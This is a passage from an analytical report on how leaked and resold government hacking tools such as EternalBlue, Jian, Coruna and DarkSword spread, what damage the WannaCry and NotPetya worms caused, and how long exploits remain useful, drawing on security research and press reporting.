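- *It needs no action by the victim.* Many earlier worms arrived by email and spread only when people opened an attachment. EternalBlue worked through a Windows file-sharing system that many computers had left open to the internet.
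- *It runs code remotely.* The attacker can make a distant computer run any program, including another copy of the worm.
- *It gains high privileges.* EternalBlue gave an attacker the highest level of control in Windows, enough to damage system files and backups as well as the user's own documents.
- *It works on very widely used software.* Halstead and Righetti set the minimum at 10 million computers. About 400 million were running versions of Windows that EternalBlue could attack if their owners had not patched them.

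The first two features let a worm spread without help, and the other two determine how much damage it can do. A spy might value the same features for different reasons. For example, a victim who doesn't have to click on anything is less likely to notice the attack. EternalBlue could therefore be useful for a worm even if the NSA did not design it for one.

### WannaCry

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the leak. It was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. From each infected computer, it searched the local network and random internet addresses for other vulnerable machines and used EternalBlue to infect them. It reached about 230,000 computers within its first seven or eight hours. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) put the eventual total at more than 300,000,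 in 150 countries. The victims included hospitals in the English National Health Service (NHS).

A researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the damage on the first day. Before encrypting any files, the worm tried to contact a gibberish web address, and if it found a live page there, it encrypted nothing. Hutchins registered the address for a small fee, so infected computers got a response. Some encryption continued, for example where a firewall blocked the address. Halstead and Righetti call the address check an accidental kill switch, but nobody has established why the code contained it. Hutchins has suggested that the worm got out before its makers had finished it. They may also have wanted a way to control its spread.

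WannaCry also collected only about $250,000 in ransom, roughly a dollar for each infected computer, and it is unclear whether North Korea was ever able to spend it. Victims had little reason to pay, because the attackers could not tell which computer a payment was for. North Korean hackers made far more from targeted thefts, including one of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

The US government publicly blamed North Korea for the worm in December 2017. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, made the accusation in a newspaper article on 18 December, according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible'* (2017), and repeated it at a White House briefing the next day. US prosecutors later indicted three North Koreans for making the worm.

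### NotPetya

The second worm, NotPetya, struck on 27 June. The attackers had tampered with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80 percent of Ukrainian companies used, and delivered the worm through it. Once inside an organisation, NotPetya spread across the network with EternalBlue and another leaked NSA exploit, EternalRomance. It also used a free tool called Mimikatz to take passwords from the memory of infected computers, then logged in to other machines with them. That allowed it to infect computers that had Microsoft's patch installed.

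NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files, so the demand was probably a disguise. Unlike WannaCry, it did not search the internet for new victims. It still spread beyond Ukraine because some international companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to networks elsewhere. The worm reached the Danish shipping company Maersk this way and nearly wiped all its data. It also hit many Russian companies.

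The British and American governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018. Baram, in *The Theft and Reuse of Advanced Offensive Cyber Weapons*, published about a year after the attacks, also blames Russia, as do Halstead and Righetti. They judge that Russia aimed to damage Ukraine, with which it was in conflict, and did not intend to harm Russian companies.

### Was the leak a natural experiment?

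The leak suddenly gave anyone access to an exploit that had belonged to the NSA. This created a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor and leaves most others alone, so researchers can see what difference that factor makes. Halstead and Righetti compare what happened next with a list of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023, compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Nearly all of the worms date from 2008 or earlier. After that there were none for eight years, then two within eleven weeks of the leak, and no more up to 2023.

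They conclude that most people can't make a worm like WannaCry mainly because they can't develop an elite exploit. According to press reports, the NSA's analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used. Ransomware like WannaCry's now sells for around $1,000, and the remaining software was free, apart from the labour of putting it together.

WannaCry fits this account well. On 9 February 2017, two months before the leak, researchers found an early version that could not spread by itself. North Korea already had the ransomware, then, and within four weeks of the leak it had a working worm. North Korea might have found another way to spread the program, but the timing suggests that EternalBlue provided the missing ability.

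The case that the leak made a difference is weaker for Russia. Halstead and Righetti estimate a roughly 95 percent chance that a leading cyber power such as Russia can develop elite exploits. Work on NotPetya had started in December 2016, and the hackers may have had the NSA exploits by February 2017, before the public release. Russia had also gained access to Ukrainian companies independently, through M.E.Doc, and the worm could spread with stolen passwords. NotPetya would probably have done serious damage without EternalBlue, though nobody has measured how much the exploit added.

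Halstead and Righetti offer two explanations for why these governments used the leaked tools. Either they had no comparable exploits, or they had some and did not want to waste them, since using a secret exploit in a worm would have exposed it, while EternalBlue was already public. The first explanation means that the leak gave an actor a new ability, and the second that it made a capable actor more willing to attack. They cannot tell which is right, though they think the first explanation is less likely for Russia than for North Korea. They point out that in both cases even governments were short of elite exploits.

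Both worms contained the leaked code, so coincidence is not a serious explanation. But two attacks are too small a sample to show how often a leak would lead to an attack like these. The Shadow Brokers' earlier releases led to no major worm, perhaps because those tools were less powerful. In 2021, a Chinese state-sponsored group used an elite exploit against tens of thousands of organisations that ran Microsoft's Exchange email software. Microsoft considered the exploit suitable for a worm, but Johansmeyer's list has no worm from that year, so the attacker's aims evidently matter as well as the exploit.

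Individual hackers could also download EternalBlue, and individuals had released many of the worms of the early 2000s. But no individual is known to have turned EternalBlue into anything as destructive as WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti infer that doing so still takes considerable skill, at least if the work has to be finished before most computers are patched. Even North Korea's programmers made numerous errors. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools, compared with WannaCry's two. It carried no destructive payload, and its author withdrew it within weeks after it attracted press attention. EternalRocks shows that somebody else could build a complicated worm from the leaked tools, but we don't know how skilled its author was or whether anyone helped.

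Estimates of the labour involved are very uncertain. The NSA spent about a year on EternalBlue, but outsiders don't know how many people worked on it. If between one and five people did, it took 12 to 60 person-months. Halstead and Righetti's similar guesses for WannaCry range from 3 to 25 person-months. Because these ranges overlap, WannaCry could have taken more work than EternalBlue, although the middle estimates are 12 person-months for WannaCry and 36 for EternalBlue.

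They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely different attackers were to manage each part within a year. The table gives their own estimates first, then the median answers of the experts and the superforecasters.

| Attacker | Develop an elite exploit | Build the rest of the worm |
|---|---|---|
| One professional hacker | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 8%, 0%, 7% |
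| Ten experienced hackers | 6%, 1%, 25% | 33%, 5%, 50% |
| A state team of 100 | 33%, 27%, 70% | 100%, 55%, 95% |
| A state team of 1,000 | 95%, 94%, 95% | 100%, 98%, 99% |

In nearly all the answers, the exploit is the harder part, often by a wide margin. But only four experts replied, and Halstead and Righetti had moved some of their own figures towards the survey's answers, so their agreement with the experts is not independent confirmation. The experts' 55 percent is also odd, because North Korea, the main example of the kind of state in the third row, had already built such a worm.

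The evidence suggests that EternalBlue removed a real obstacle for North Korea and probably made Russia's attack worse. An individual hacker who got the exploit was past the largest obstacle, but apparently still faced others. North Korea needed no help from the people who had designed the weapon, unlike the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk.

### What the two worms cost

Halstead and Righetti's main estimates are about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Other published figures vary widely. For NotPetya, Baram mentions "millions of dollars", while Bossert gave a figure of $10 billion or more without a public calculation. For WannaCry, some publications attribute an estimate of $4 billion to an insurance analysis company, and others attribute $8 billion to the same company. Halstead and Righetti could not find the original estimate.

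Such figures combine many different losses. An infected company loses sales while its computers are down, then pays to repair or replace them. Its customers may lose money when goods do not arrive. No authority adds up these losses across countries, so researchers extrapolate from a few known victims. Halstead and Righetti count only economic costs, which leaves out any harm to hospital patients' health.

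For NotPetya, they rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, the only one they found that explained its methods. Crosignani's team identified eight companies outside Ukraine that had reported losses, which totaled $1.8 billion. The team then compared those companies' customers with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country, and found that the customers' profits had fallen by about $7.3 billion. The combined $9.1 billion is around $12 billion in 2026 dollars.

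This estimate could be too high because some sales were only delayed and others may have gone to competitors, in which case the economy as a whole lost less than the victims did. It could also be too low because the study left out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. Adjusting for the missing countries and organisations raises the total to roughly $17 billion.

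A second method gives a much lower estimate. Ukraine's finance minister said that NotPetya had cost 0.5 percent of the country's annual output, or about $560 million. Halstead and Righetti divided this by an estimated 500,000 infections in Ukraine, then assumed that an infection cost more in richer countries, in proportion to income per person, which gave a worldwide total of $2.6 billion. They trust this estimate less than the first because nobody can verify the minister's figure, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". The number of infections is also uncertain because it comes from one anonymous expert's observations. Their range for NotPetya is $3 billion to $10 billion.

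The WannaCry figure is less certain still. The upper limit multiplies NotPetya's cost of around $17,000 per infected computer by 230,000 infections, which gives about $4 billion, or about $5 billion with the higher count of 300,000. WannaCry probably cost less per computer because it did less damage to each one. The lower estimate, around $1 billion, starts from a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million and scales it up to the whole health service and then to the world. But the British government estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. Scaling the £6 million and £92 million estimates in proportion to the NHS budget gives worldwide totals of $4.4 billion and $68 billion, so how researchers treat one victim can change the total by tens of billions of dollars.

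Halstead and Righetti say the two worms may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. This claim depends on rejecting some much larger estimates for older worms, including $65 billion for SoBig, which spread by email in 2003. They have good reason to reject them, because figures presented at a single congressional hearing that year ranged from $500 million to $30 billion for SoBig, and many of the largest estimates from that period came from a company that kept its methods secret and stood to profit from publicity.

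### How much worse could they have been?

Halstead and Righetti argue that fairly small changes could have made both worms much more destructive. WannaCry's creators could have left out the kill switch, and NotPetya's creators could have let it spread between organisations over the internet. Either group could have used a flaw for which no patch existed. Halstead and Righetti used four methods to estimate the damage such a worst-case worm might have done in 2017.

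| Method | Main assumption | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry run for longer | Infections double every 1.2 hours and costs rise in proportion | $6 billion after two more hours, $210 billion after eight, $3.9 trillion after thirteen |
| Apply Ukraine's loss to the world | Every country loses 0.5 percent of annual output | $408 billion |
| Replace destroyed computers | The worm destroys 5 percent of the world's 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
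| Use scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's | A worm that arrives by email encrypts about 30 to 73 million computers | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The first method's answer depends heavily on a simple assumption. Infections cannot keep doubling at the same rate, because a worm runs out of new computers to infect and owners start disconnecting theirs. Costs would also rise more slowly than infections, since a company that has already shut down loses little more when the worm reaches its remaining computers. Halstead and Righetti think these objections make damage above $100 billion less plausible. The third row's figure of $25 billion is an arithmetic error. Five percent of 2 billion computers is 100 million, which at $500 each would cost $50 billion.

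They settle on about $100 billion, close to the lower end of the Lloyd's scenarios. This figure depends on a judgement about which assumptions are least unreasonable, so it is much weaker than the estimates of what the worms actually cost. There is better evidence that WannaCry could have spread much further. The security company Kryptos Logic calculated that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections, compared with the 230,000 that occurred before Hutchins activated it.

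The same worms would also spread less easily now. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected, and newer security software can detect a machine that suddenly starts contacting thousands of others. An attacker today would need a more complicated worm, and Halstead and Righetti put a rough upper limit of about $150 billion on what it could cost.

### Who used EternalBlue afterwards

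EternalBlue stayed in use after the two worms had died down. According to Baram, the security company Symantec reported in February 2018, eleven months after the patch, that an Iran-based hacking group was using it. The Cipher Brief reports that EternalBlue's later users included criminal organisations and foreign intelligence agencies, and that their targets included medical, transport and financial institutions. It also links EternalBlue to attacks on the American cities of Allentown, San Antonio and Baltimore. The Baltimore link is doubtful, because a member of Congress from Maryland said in 2019 that the NSA had told him it had no evidence that EternalBlue was involved.

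Baram argues that stolen tools will appeal especially to countries with less advanced technology, because they can save the cost of research and have fewer computers of their own at risk. She expected such theft and reuse to increase. The Iranian case supports her point about cost, since a free exploit was still useful almost a year after the flaw it used became public. But the later users could attack only computers that still lacked an old patch, and none of them produced another worm on the scale of WannaCry or NotPetya in the years Johansmeyer's list covers.

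## By what routes have other hacking tools spread?

The Shadow Brokers gave the NSA's tools to everyone at once. Other government-grade tools have passed more quietly from one holder to the next, sometimes for years before anyone else noticed. The documented cases fall under four routes:

- *Capture in use*: the target of an attack, or somebody watching the target's network, records the tool and copies it.
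- *Insider sale*: a person with authorised access takes a copy and sells it.
- *Resale*: a broker or customer passes on a tool that somebody else made.
- *Publication*: somebody puts the tool online for anyone to download.

A single tool can spread by several of these routes. The Shadow Brokers published the tools they leaked, for example, but it isn't publicly known whether the leak began with an insider or a compromised server.

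### Capture in use: Buckeye

An attacker who uses an exploit over a network has to send it to the target's computer, so the victim receives a copy. Most victims never notice, but an intelligence service that does can study the code and reuse it.

In May 2019, Symantec's *Buckeye* described a Chinese-linked espionage group of the same name, also called APT3, that had used NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* reports that researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security. On 31 March 2016, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. It used a tool built to install DoublePulsar, a backdoor that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. The Shadow Brokers did not release DoublePulsar until April 2017.

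The dates rule out the public leak as Buckeye's source, and differences in the code also suggest a different source. Buckeye's DoublePulsar could attack newer versions of Windows than the leaked one and had an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thought the original authors might have written. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the NSA program that manages DoublePulsar and related tools. A thief with access to the NSA's whole collection would probably have taken FuzzBunch too, so Buckeye seems to have obtained only a few pieces of the collection.

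Buckeye made at least one missing piece itself. Its exploit used the same Windows flaw as two NSA exploits, and all three needed information about the target computer's memory before they could take control. Buckeye got this information differently from the NSA, through a second flaw that Microsoft did not know about until Symantec reported it in 2018. This fits Symantec's preferred explanation, that Buckeye watched an NSA attack and built its own version from the recorded network traffic. Symantec called this only one possibility, but it had less evidence for the alternatives, a poorly secured NSA server or a rogue insider.

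Buckeye appeared to stop work in mid-2017, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members that November, but somebody went on using the copied tools until at least September 2018. The newest sample of the exploit tool that Symantec found dated from March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had passed the tools on or was still active.

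### Capture in use: Jian

The evidence of copying is stronger in a second case. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) examines Jian, an exploit that another Chinese-linked group, APT31, used to gain full control of Windows computers it had already entered. Microsoft had attributed the exploit to APT31 in March 2017. Itkin and Cohen, who work at the security company Check Point, searched for other files containing one of Jian's internal tables, hoping to find more work by the same programmers. They found two NSA tools from the Shadow Brokers' leak.

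Jian and the NSA exploit, EpMe, use the same flaw, but this is weak evidence of copying because two groups can find a flaw independently. The arbitrary choices they share are stronger evidence. Both lay out a set of fake objects in memory in the same order and use the same print job number and screen coordinates. Both also give a printer driver the same two-character name, which colleagues of Itkin and Cohen fluent in Chinese, Japanese and Korean found meaningless. The exploit still worked when Itkin and Cohen changed these values, so a second programmer would have had no technical reason to choose them.

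Other details show that Jian was copied from the NSA's exploit, EpMe. Jian contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code made sense in EpMe, which shared a module with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. Jian's programmers had also changed a numbering scheme halfway, which introduced an error, and left in a message that described the wrong kind of flaw. They apparently adapted and used the exploit without fully understanding it.

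The NSA's files date from 2013 and the oldest part of Jian is dated October 2014, so the copying took perhaps a year. Programmers can forge such dates, but several separate traces in the finished tool agree on 2015. Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had obtained the exploit files themselves, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions, and had not rebuilt them from network traffic as Buckeye may have done. They suggest that APT31 captured the files when the NSA attacked a Chinese target or another network that APT31 was also watching. They also allow that APT31 may have attacked the NSA's own infrastructure, which would make this a theft from storage.

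The NSA could not make a foreign copier use its exploit sparingly, and it eventually lost the exploit because of the copying. The American defence company Lockheed Martin detected Jian and reported it to Microsoft, whose March 2017 patch stopped both Jian and EpMe from working.

### An insider sale: Peter Williams

Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the American government and its close allies. It keeps its most sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Peter Williams, a Trenchant executive who had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, nonetheless copied tools onto a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, according to the journalist Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. He then removed anything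 that identified him or Trenchant and sent the code to Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells exploits.

Williams first contacted Operation Zero in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. Over the next three years he sold it at least eight exploit components, each under a separate written contract. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

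Williams's contracts promised him up to $4 million, but he received $1.3 million, according to the sentencing announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. Zetter notes that court documents put the upfront payments at more than $1.3 million, so the total may be somewhat higher. He received less than the maximum largely because Operation Zero generally paid one part after checking that the code worked and promised the rest if it kept working. His first contract was worth about $240,000, and one in December 2023 was worth $2 million. The last, in June 2025, promised $300,000 at once and two later payments of $100,000, the second due in September, the month after he confessed in August.

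Such terms make sense for a product that a software update can break. In one case, Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Exploit sellers sometimes find a way around a patch or adjust their code to keep it working, which requires someone who understands the code. Operation Zero was therefore buying some of Williams's skill along with the files.

Prosecutors also put Trenchant's loss at $35 million, but this figure is weak because it came from Williams, who told the FBI he thought two of the eight tools were worth about that much. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that the court later set his total restitution at $11.3 million. Both sums concern the companies' lost business and leave out any harm to people whose devices the buyers attacked.

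Trenchant had learned from the FBI in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. It opened an internal investigation and had Williams, who became general manager that month, oversee it. The company later fired one of his subordinates, who says he leaked nothing. Williams meanwhile kept selling, and he signed the June 2025 contract knowing that the FBI was investigating the theft.

He did not control what happened to the tools after he sold them. He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero on the day he was sentenced. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026) reports that the Treasury said the company had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury did not name the buyer.

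Williams's lawyer argued that he had sold only the tools he thought least likely to cause harm. Outsiders cannot judge this claim because the court sealed the evidence about the tools, but prosecutors said the tools could have given a buyer access to millions of devices. The lawyer also argued that prosecutors could not show Williams knew the broker, Operation Zero, would resell the tools to a foreign government. This is hard to accept, because Operation Zero openly advertised that it supplied the Russian government.

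### Resale: the Coruna iPhone kit

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes how one set of hacking tools passed through three groups of users in less than a year. The kit, also called Coruna, contained 23 exploits arranged in five chains, each combining several exploits to get past an iPhone's successive layers of defence. It could take over an iPhone when its owner visited a website carrying the code, if the phone ran a version of iOS, Apple's operating system, released between September 2019 and December 2023.

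In February 2025, Google captured part of an exploit chain that a customer of a surveillance company used in an attack. Neither the company nor the customer has been named. Google describes the operations as highly targeted.

That summer, the same code turned up on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including ones for industrial equipment, retail tools and local services. The group using it, which Google suspects of spying for Russia, delivered the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area.

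By the end of the year, the whole kit was on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, most of them about finance. The sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone, wherever its owner was. Google attributes them to a group that operates from China and is after money. On one site, the group had installed a test version that revealed the names of the kit and its individual exploits.

The criminals kept the exploits but ran their own program afterwards. It looked for cryptocurrency wallets and searched the owner's notes for phrases such as "bank account". Its internal messages were in Chinese, and Google thought an AI model might have written some of them. The makers of WannaCry had also added their own program to somebody else's exploit. Coruna compromised at least 42,000 devices, according to The CyberWire. The security company iVerify called this the "first known mass iOS attack", as quoted in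 Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

Google Threat Intelligence Group established that the three groups used the same code, and in what order it saw them use it. It says how the kit spread "is unclear", though it suspects an active market in "second hand" exploits. Resale is therefore a reasonable inference, but no sale has been documented. The kit may also have changed hands in a different order from the one in which Google saw it used. For example, the Chinese group could have bought it from the Russian group's supplier or copied it from a Ukrainian website.

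The age of the exploits gives some support to the idea of a second-hand market. Apple had patched the browser flaw more than a year before Google found it in February 2025. A spy agency whose targets keep their phones up to date would have had little further use for the exploit and little to lose by selling it.

### Who made Coruna?

Google did not name Coruna's maker but noted that the programmers had documented the exploits in native English. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, told *Wired* that the code looked like other tools that researchers had publicly attributed to the US government. Two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools later told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Both spoke anonymously, so nobody else can check what they knew.

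Kaspersky's *Coruna* adds evidence from the code. In 2023, Kaspersky noticed suspicious traffic from iPhones on its office network and discovered a spying campaign, which it named Operation Triangulation. Details of two flaws used in that campaign later became public, and other researchers wrote their own exploits for them, so finding the same flaws in Coruna did not show a connection. But Kaspersky found that one of Coruna's exploits was an updated version of the Triangulation code. Four others used the same underlying source code, including two written after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. In a separate announcement, Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the same author had made the relevant exploits in Coruna and Triangulation, but it did not say who that was.

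If the former employees are right, Williams is an obvious suspect. He was selling Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker from 2022 to 2025, and a suspected Russian group had Coruna by the summer of 2025. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) mentions this theory but describes TechCrunch's account of how the US lost control of Coruna as speculation. Court records do not show what the eight stolen components did, so the public evidence does not connect them to Coruna.

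### Publication: DarkSword

Two weeks after its Coruna report, Google disclosed another iPhone exploit chain, DarkSword. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) says that the chain used six flaws, three of them exploited as zero-days, to take over phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google had told Apple about the flaws in late 2025, and Apple had patched them all by the time of the DarkSword report.

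Several groups had been using DarkSword since at least November 2025. One targeted people in Saudi Arabia through a website that imitated Snapchat. Google linked attacks in Turkey in November and in Malaysia in January 2026 to customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company. By December, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was using DarkSword to attack visitors to Ukrainian websites.

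All the groups used nearly the same code to load the exploits, and Google concluded that each had adapted a common base from DarkSword's developers. The first group's code sometimes selected the wrong exploit for the victim's version of iOS, an error the other groups' code did not make. A Russian-language comment in the code used against Ukrainians suggests that its programmers did not know whether one setting was still needed. This looks more like several customers of one supplier than a series of thefts, though Google does not say who the developers were or how the groups got the code.

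Google published its report on 18 March 2026. Within a week, somebody had posted a newer version of DarkSword on GitHub, a website where programmers share code (Apostol 2026, *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Kit Newer Version Leaks on GitHub*). Earlier users had to hack or set up websites and steer their targets to them. TechRepublic's *New 'DarkSword' Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack* says the leaked version was far easier to deploy. Schneier (2026) reports in *DarkSword Malware* that it was in wider use by early May.

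Apostol wrote that the leak threatened hundreds of millions of devices running iOS 18 or older. That is the number of phones with old software, and it is probably higher than even the number at risk, because DarkSword did not work on versions before 18.4 and Apple had patched some later versions of iOS 18.

The person who posted DarkSword may have had no contact with its developers or their customers. Tom's Guide's *'Darksword' exploit just went global* says the leaker "appears to have captured the attack", in which case DarkSword was captured in use and then published. It would have been unusually easy to capture in a useful form because it was written entirely in JavaScript, which websites send to browsers as text, so anyone who recorded an attack could get the program's text. Most other exploits reach the victim as machine code, which takes much more work to understand. Some of DarkSword's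 users had scrambled or encrypted their copies, but the copy used against Ukrainians still contained its programmers' comments.

Google's report may have helped the DarkSword leaker find a copy. Security companies list the websites that attackers use so that others can block them, but such a list also shows where to find the exploit. Kaspersky collected every component of Coruna this way, because some of the addresses in Google's earlier report were still active when that report came out. Nobody has shown that the DarkSword leaker did the same, but the timing makes it plausible. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. But without the report, many phone owners and security teams would not have known they needed to act.

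### From spies to criminals

The table sets out the transfers. Except for Jian, the times are intervals between sightings, so the actual transfers may have taken less time.

| Tool | First known holder | Route | Next holder | Time taken | Purpose before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoublePulsar | NSA | Probably capture in use | Buckeye | Unknown, but over a year before the public leak | Spying, then spying |
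| EpMe, copied as Jian | NSA | Probably capture in use | APT31 | About a year | Spying, then spying |
| Eight exploit components | Trenchant | Insider sale | Operation Zero | Unknown for each tool; sales ran from 2022 to 2025 | Allied spying and military use, then resale |
| Coruna | A surveillance company's customer | Probably resale | Suspected Russian spies | About four to six months | Targeted surveillance, then spying on Ukrainians |
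| Coruna | Suspected Russian spies | Unknown, possibly resale | Chinese criminals | About four to six months | Spying, then theft |
| DarkSword | Surveillance customers and suspected state groups | Publication, perhaps after capture | Anyone | Over four months after first known use, and within a week of disclosure | Spying, then any purpose |

The tools that stayed with spies were still zero-days when the second group got them, which gave Buckeye and APT31 a reason to attack selectively. The Chinese criminals had no such reason, because Apple had already patched the flaws Coruna exploited. Secrecy would not have preserved the kit's value for long, and the criminals could make the most money by reaching as many outdated phones as possible. EternalBlue and DarkSword also became available to everyone only after patches existed. In these cases, a tool reached its widest group of users after it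 had stopped working on up-to-date devices.

This sample is small, and it is biased because criminals who attack thousands of phones attract attention, while a spy agency that quietly reuses a captured exploit may never. Symantec reported Buckeye's copying three years after the first known attack, and Check Point traced Jian to the NSA more than six years after APT31 had copied it. Both companies could recognise the NSA's code only because the Shadow Brokers had published the originals. Without that leak, people would probably still think APT31 had written Jian, and there may be other captured tools that nobody can identify because their originals are still secret.

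## What has limited the harm from copied hacking tools?

Anyone could download EternalBlue, but no later worm up to 2023 did as much damage as WannaCry or NotPetya. This was partly luck, as with WannaCry's kill switch, but attackers also faced more lasting obstacles. Exploits stop working on a computer once its owner installs a patch, and some cyberweapons work against only one kind of target. Running an attack usually takes people and equipment that do not come with the code. Many of the attackers able to do the most damage have also had good reasons to avoid doing it.

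### Exploits expire

Max Smeets, a political scientist who studies military hacking, argued in 2017 that cyberweapons are transitory, meaning they can cause harm only for a limited time. Hall and Rowe (2018), in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, summarise his argument and distinguish single-use weapons from perishable ones, which people often confuse. A single-use weapon stops working because the victim notices the attack and the software's maker fixes the flaw. A perishable weapon loses its value even if nobody uses it, because someone else may find the flaw or a routine update may remove it by accident.

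How quickly a cyberweapon stops working depends on how its owner uses it. An attack that shuts down a whole system is obvious at once, while a spying tool may go unnoticed for years. Attacking more computers raises the chance of discovery, but also the chance that some victims will be slow to patch.

The best data on secret exploits come from a group of exploit developers that RAND, a research institute, calls BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted 1.5 years or less, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. More than half of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the average comes from a statistical model that assumes a constant risk of exposure.

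Ablon and Bogart also measured rediscovery, which happens when somebody else independently finds the same flaw. Two companies found Heartbleed within days of each other, for example. A rediscovery rate means little without the period it covers. If BUSBY had removed known flaws from its stockpile once a year, outsiders would have found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stockpile in a typical year. With removal every 90 days, the figure was under 1 percent per 90-day period. Over the full 14 years, it was 40 percent.

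The two main results are not fully consistent. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies that 13 or 14 percent of exploits expire each year, more than twice the rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent. The calculations covered different numbers of exploits (127 and 192), and the yearly rediscovery rates varied widely, so 5.7 percent may be too low as a long-run estimate. An earlier RAND estimate was about 10 percent.

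Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, but critics of government stockpiles worry more about foreign spies who find the same flaw and keep it secret. The study also doesn't cover copying. Buckeye and APT31 apparently got NSA exploits by capturing them, which can happen no matter how hard the flaw is to find.

Other estimates are much shorter. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the average was closer to one year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). In a RAND study of 233 flaws from public databases, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues found that most kinds lasted a few months (*Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*). Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate measures.

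| Estimate | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group finds the flaw | The flaw becomes public | 6.9 years on average |
| Brown | Not stated | Not stated | About 1 year on average |
| Bilge and Dumitras (2012), cited by Hall and Rowe | The first attack | Somebody discovers the attack | Up to 312 days on average |
| Tierney and colleagues, desktop operating systems | The last major release before discovery | The maker releases a patch | 82 days (median) |
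| Tierney and colleagues, home network equipment and connected devices | The last major release before discovery | The maker releases a patch | 1,169 days (median) |

Tierney and colleagues could count only flaws that somebody had already found and patched, so they missed the longest-lived ones. They also had to guess when each flaw first appeared, and many flaws are probably older than the latest major release. BUSBY's records include flaws that were still secret, but they come from one group, which may have been unusually good at finding obscure flaws.

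Even on the shorter estimates, a thief who keeps an exploit secret may be able to use it for months. Expiry protects better against a thief who publishes the exploit, because the software's maker then learns of the flaw and can fix it.

### Many owners are slow to patch

About 600,000 websites were at risk when the Heartbleed patch came out in April 2014, and Hall and Rowe report that only half had installed it two months later. In January 2017, a search found almost 200,000 devices still vulnerable to Heartbleed. A scan of 80 million internet addresses in July 2017 found 50,000 systems vulnerable to EternalBlue, four months after Microsoft patched the flaw and two months after WannaCry. Such scans miss computers inside company networks, which a worm can reach once it has infected one machine there.

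Some owners turn off automatic updates because patches interrupt their work or cause faults, and many organisations test each update before installing it. Other flaws never get a patch, including those in products that nobody maintains any more, which Ablon and Bogart call "immortal".

Attackers can also strike before even careful owners have updated. Microsoft patched one Windows flaw on 11 November 2014, somebody published an exploit for it the next day, and there was evidence of attacks by 14 November. Criminals therefore do not need a zero-day if they are content to attack devices that have not been updated. The group that used Coruna, for example, attacked outdated iPhones.

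Patching still reduces the number of possible victims, and it protects the most careful owners first. An old exploit may be useless to a spy targeting one well-defended ministry, but a thief who will accept any thousand victims can keep using it for years.

### Stuxnet's payload fitted one kind of plant

Security researchers found Stuxnet in 2010 and soon published detailed analyses of it, so other hackers could study the code and copy parts of it, but nobody is known to have used the code to damage a second plant.

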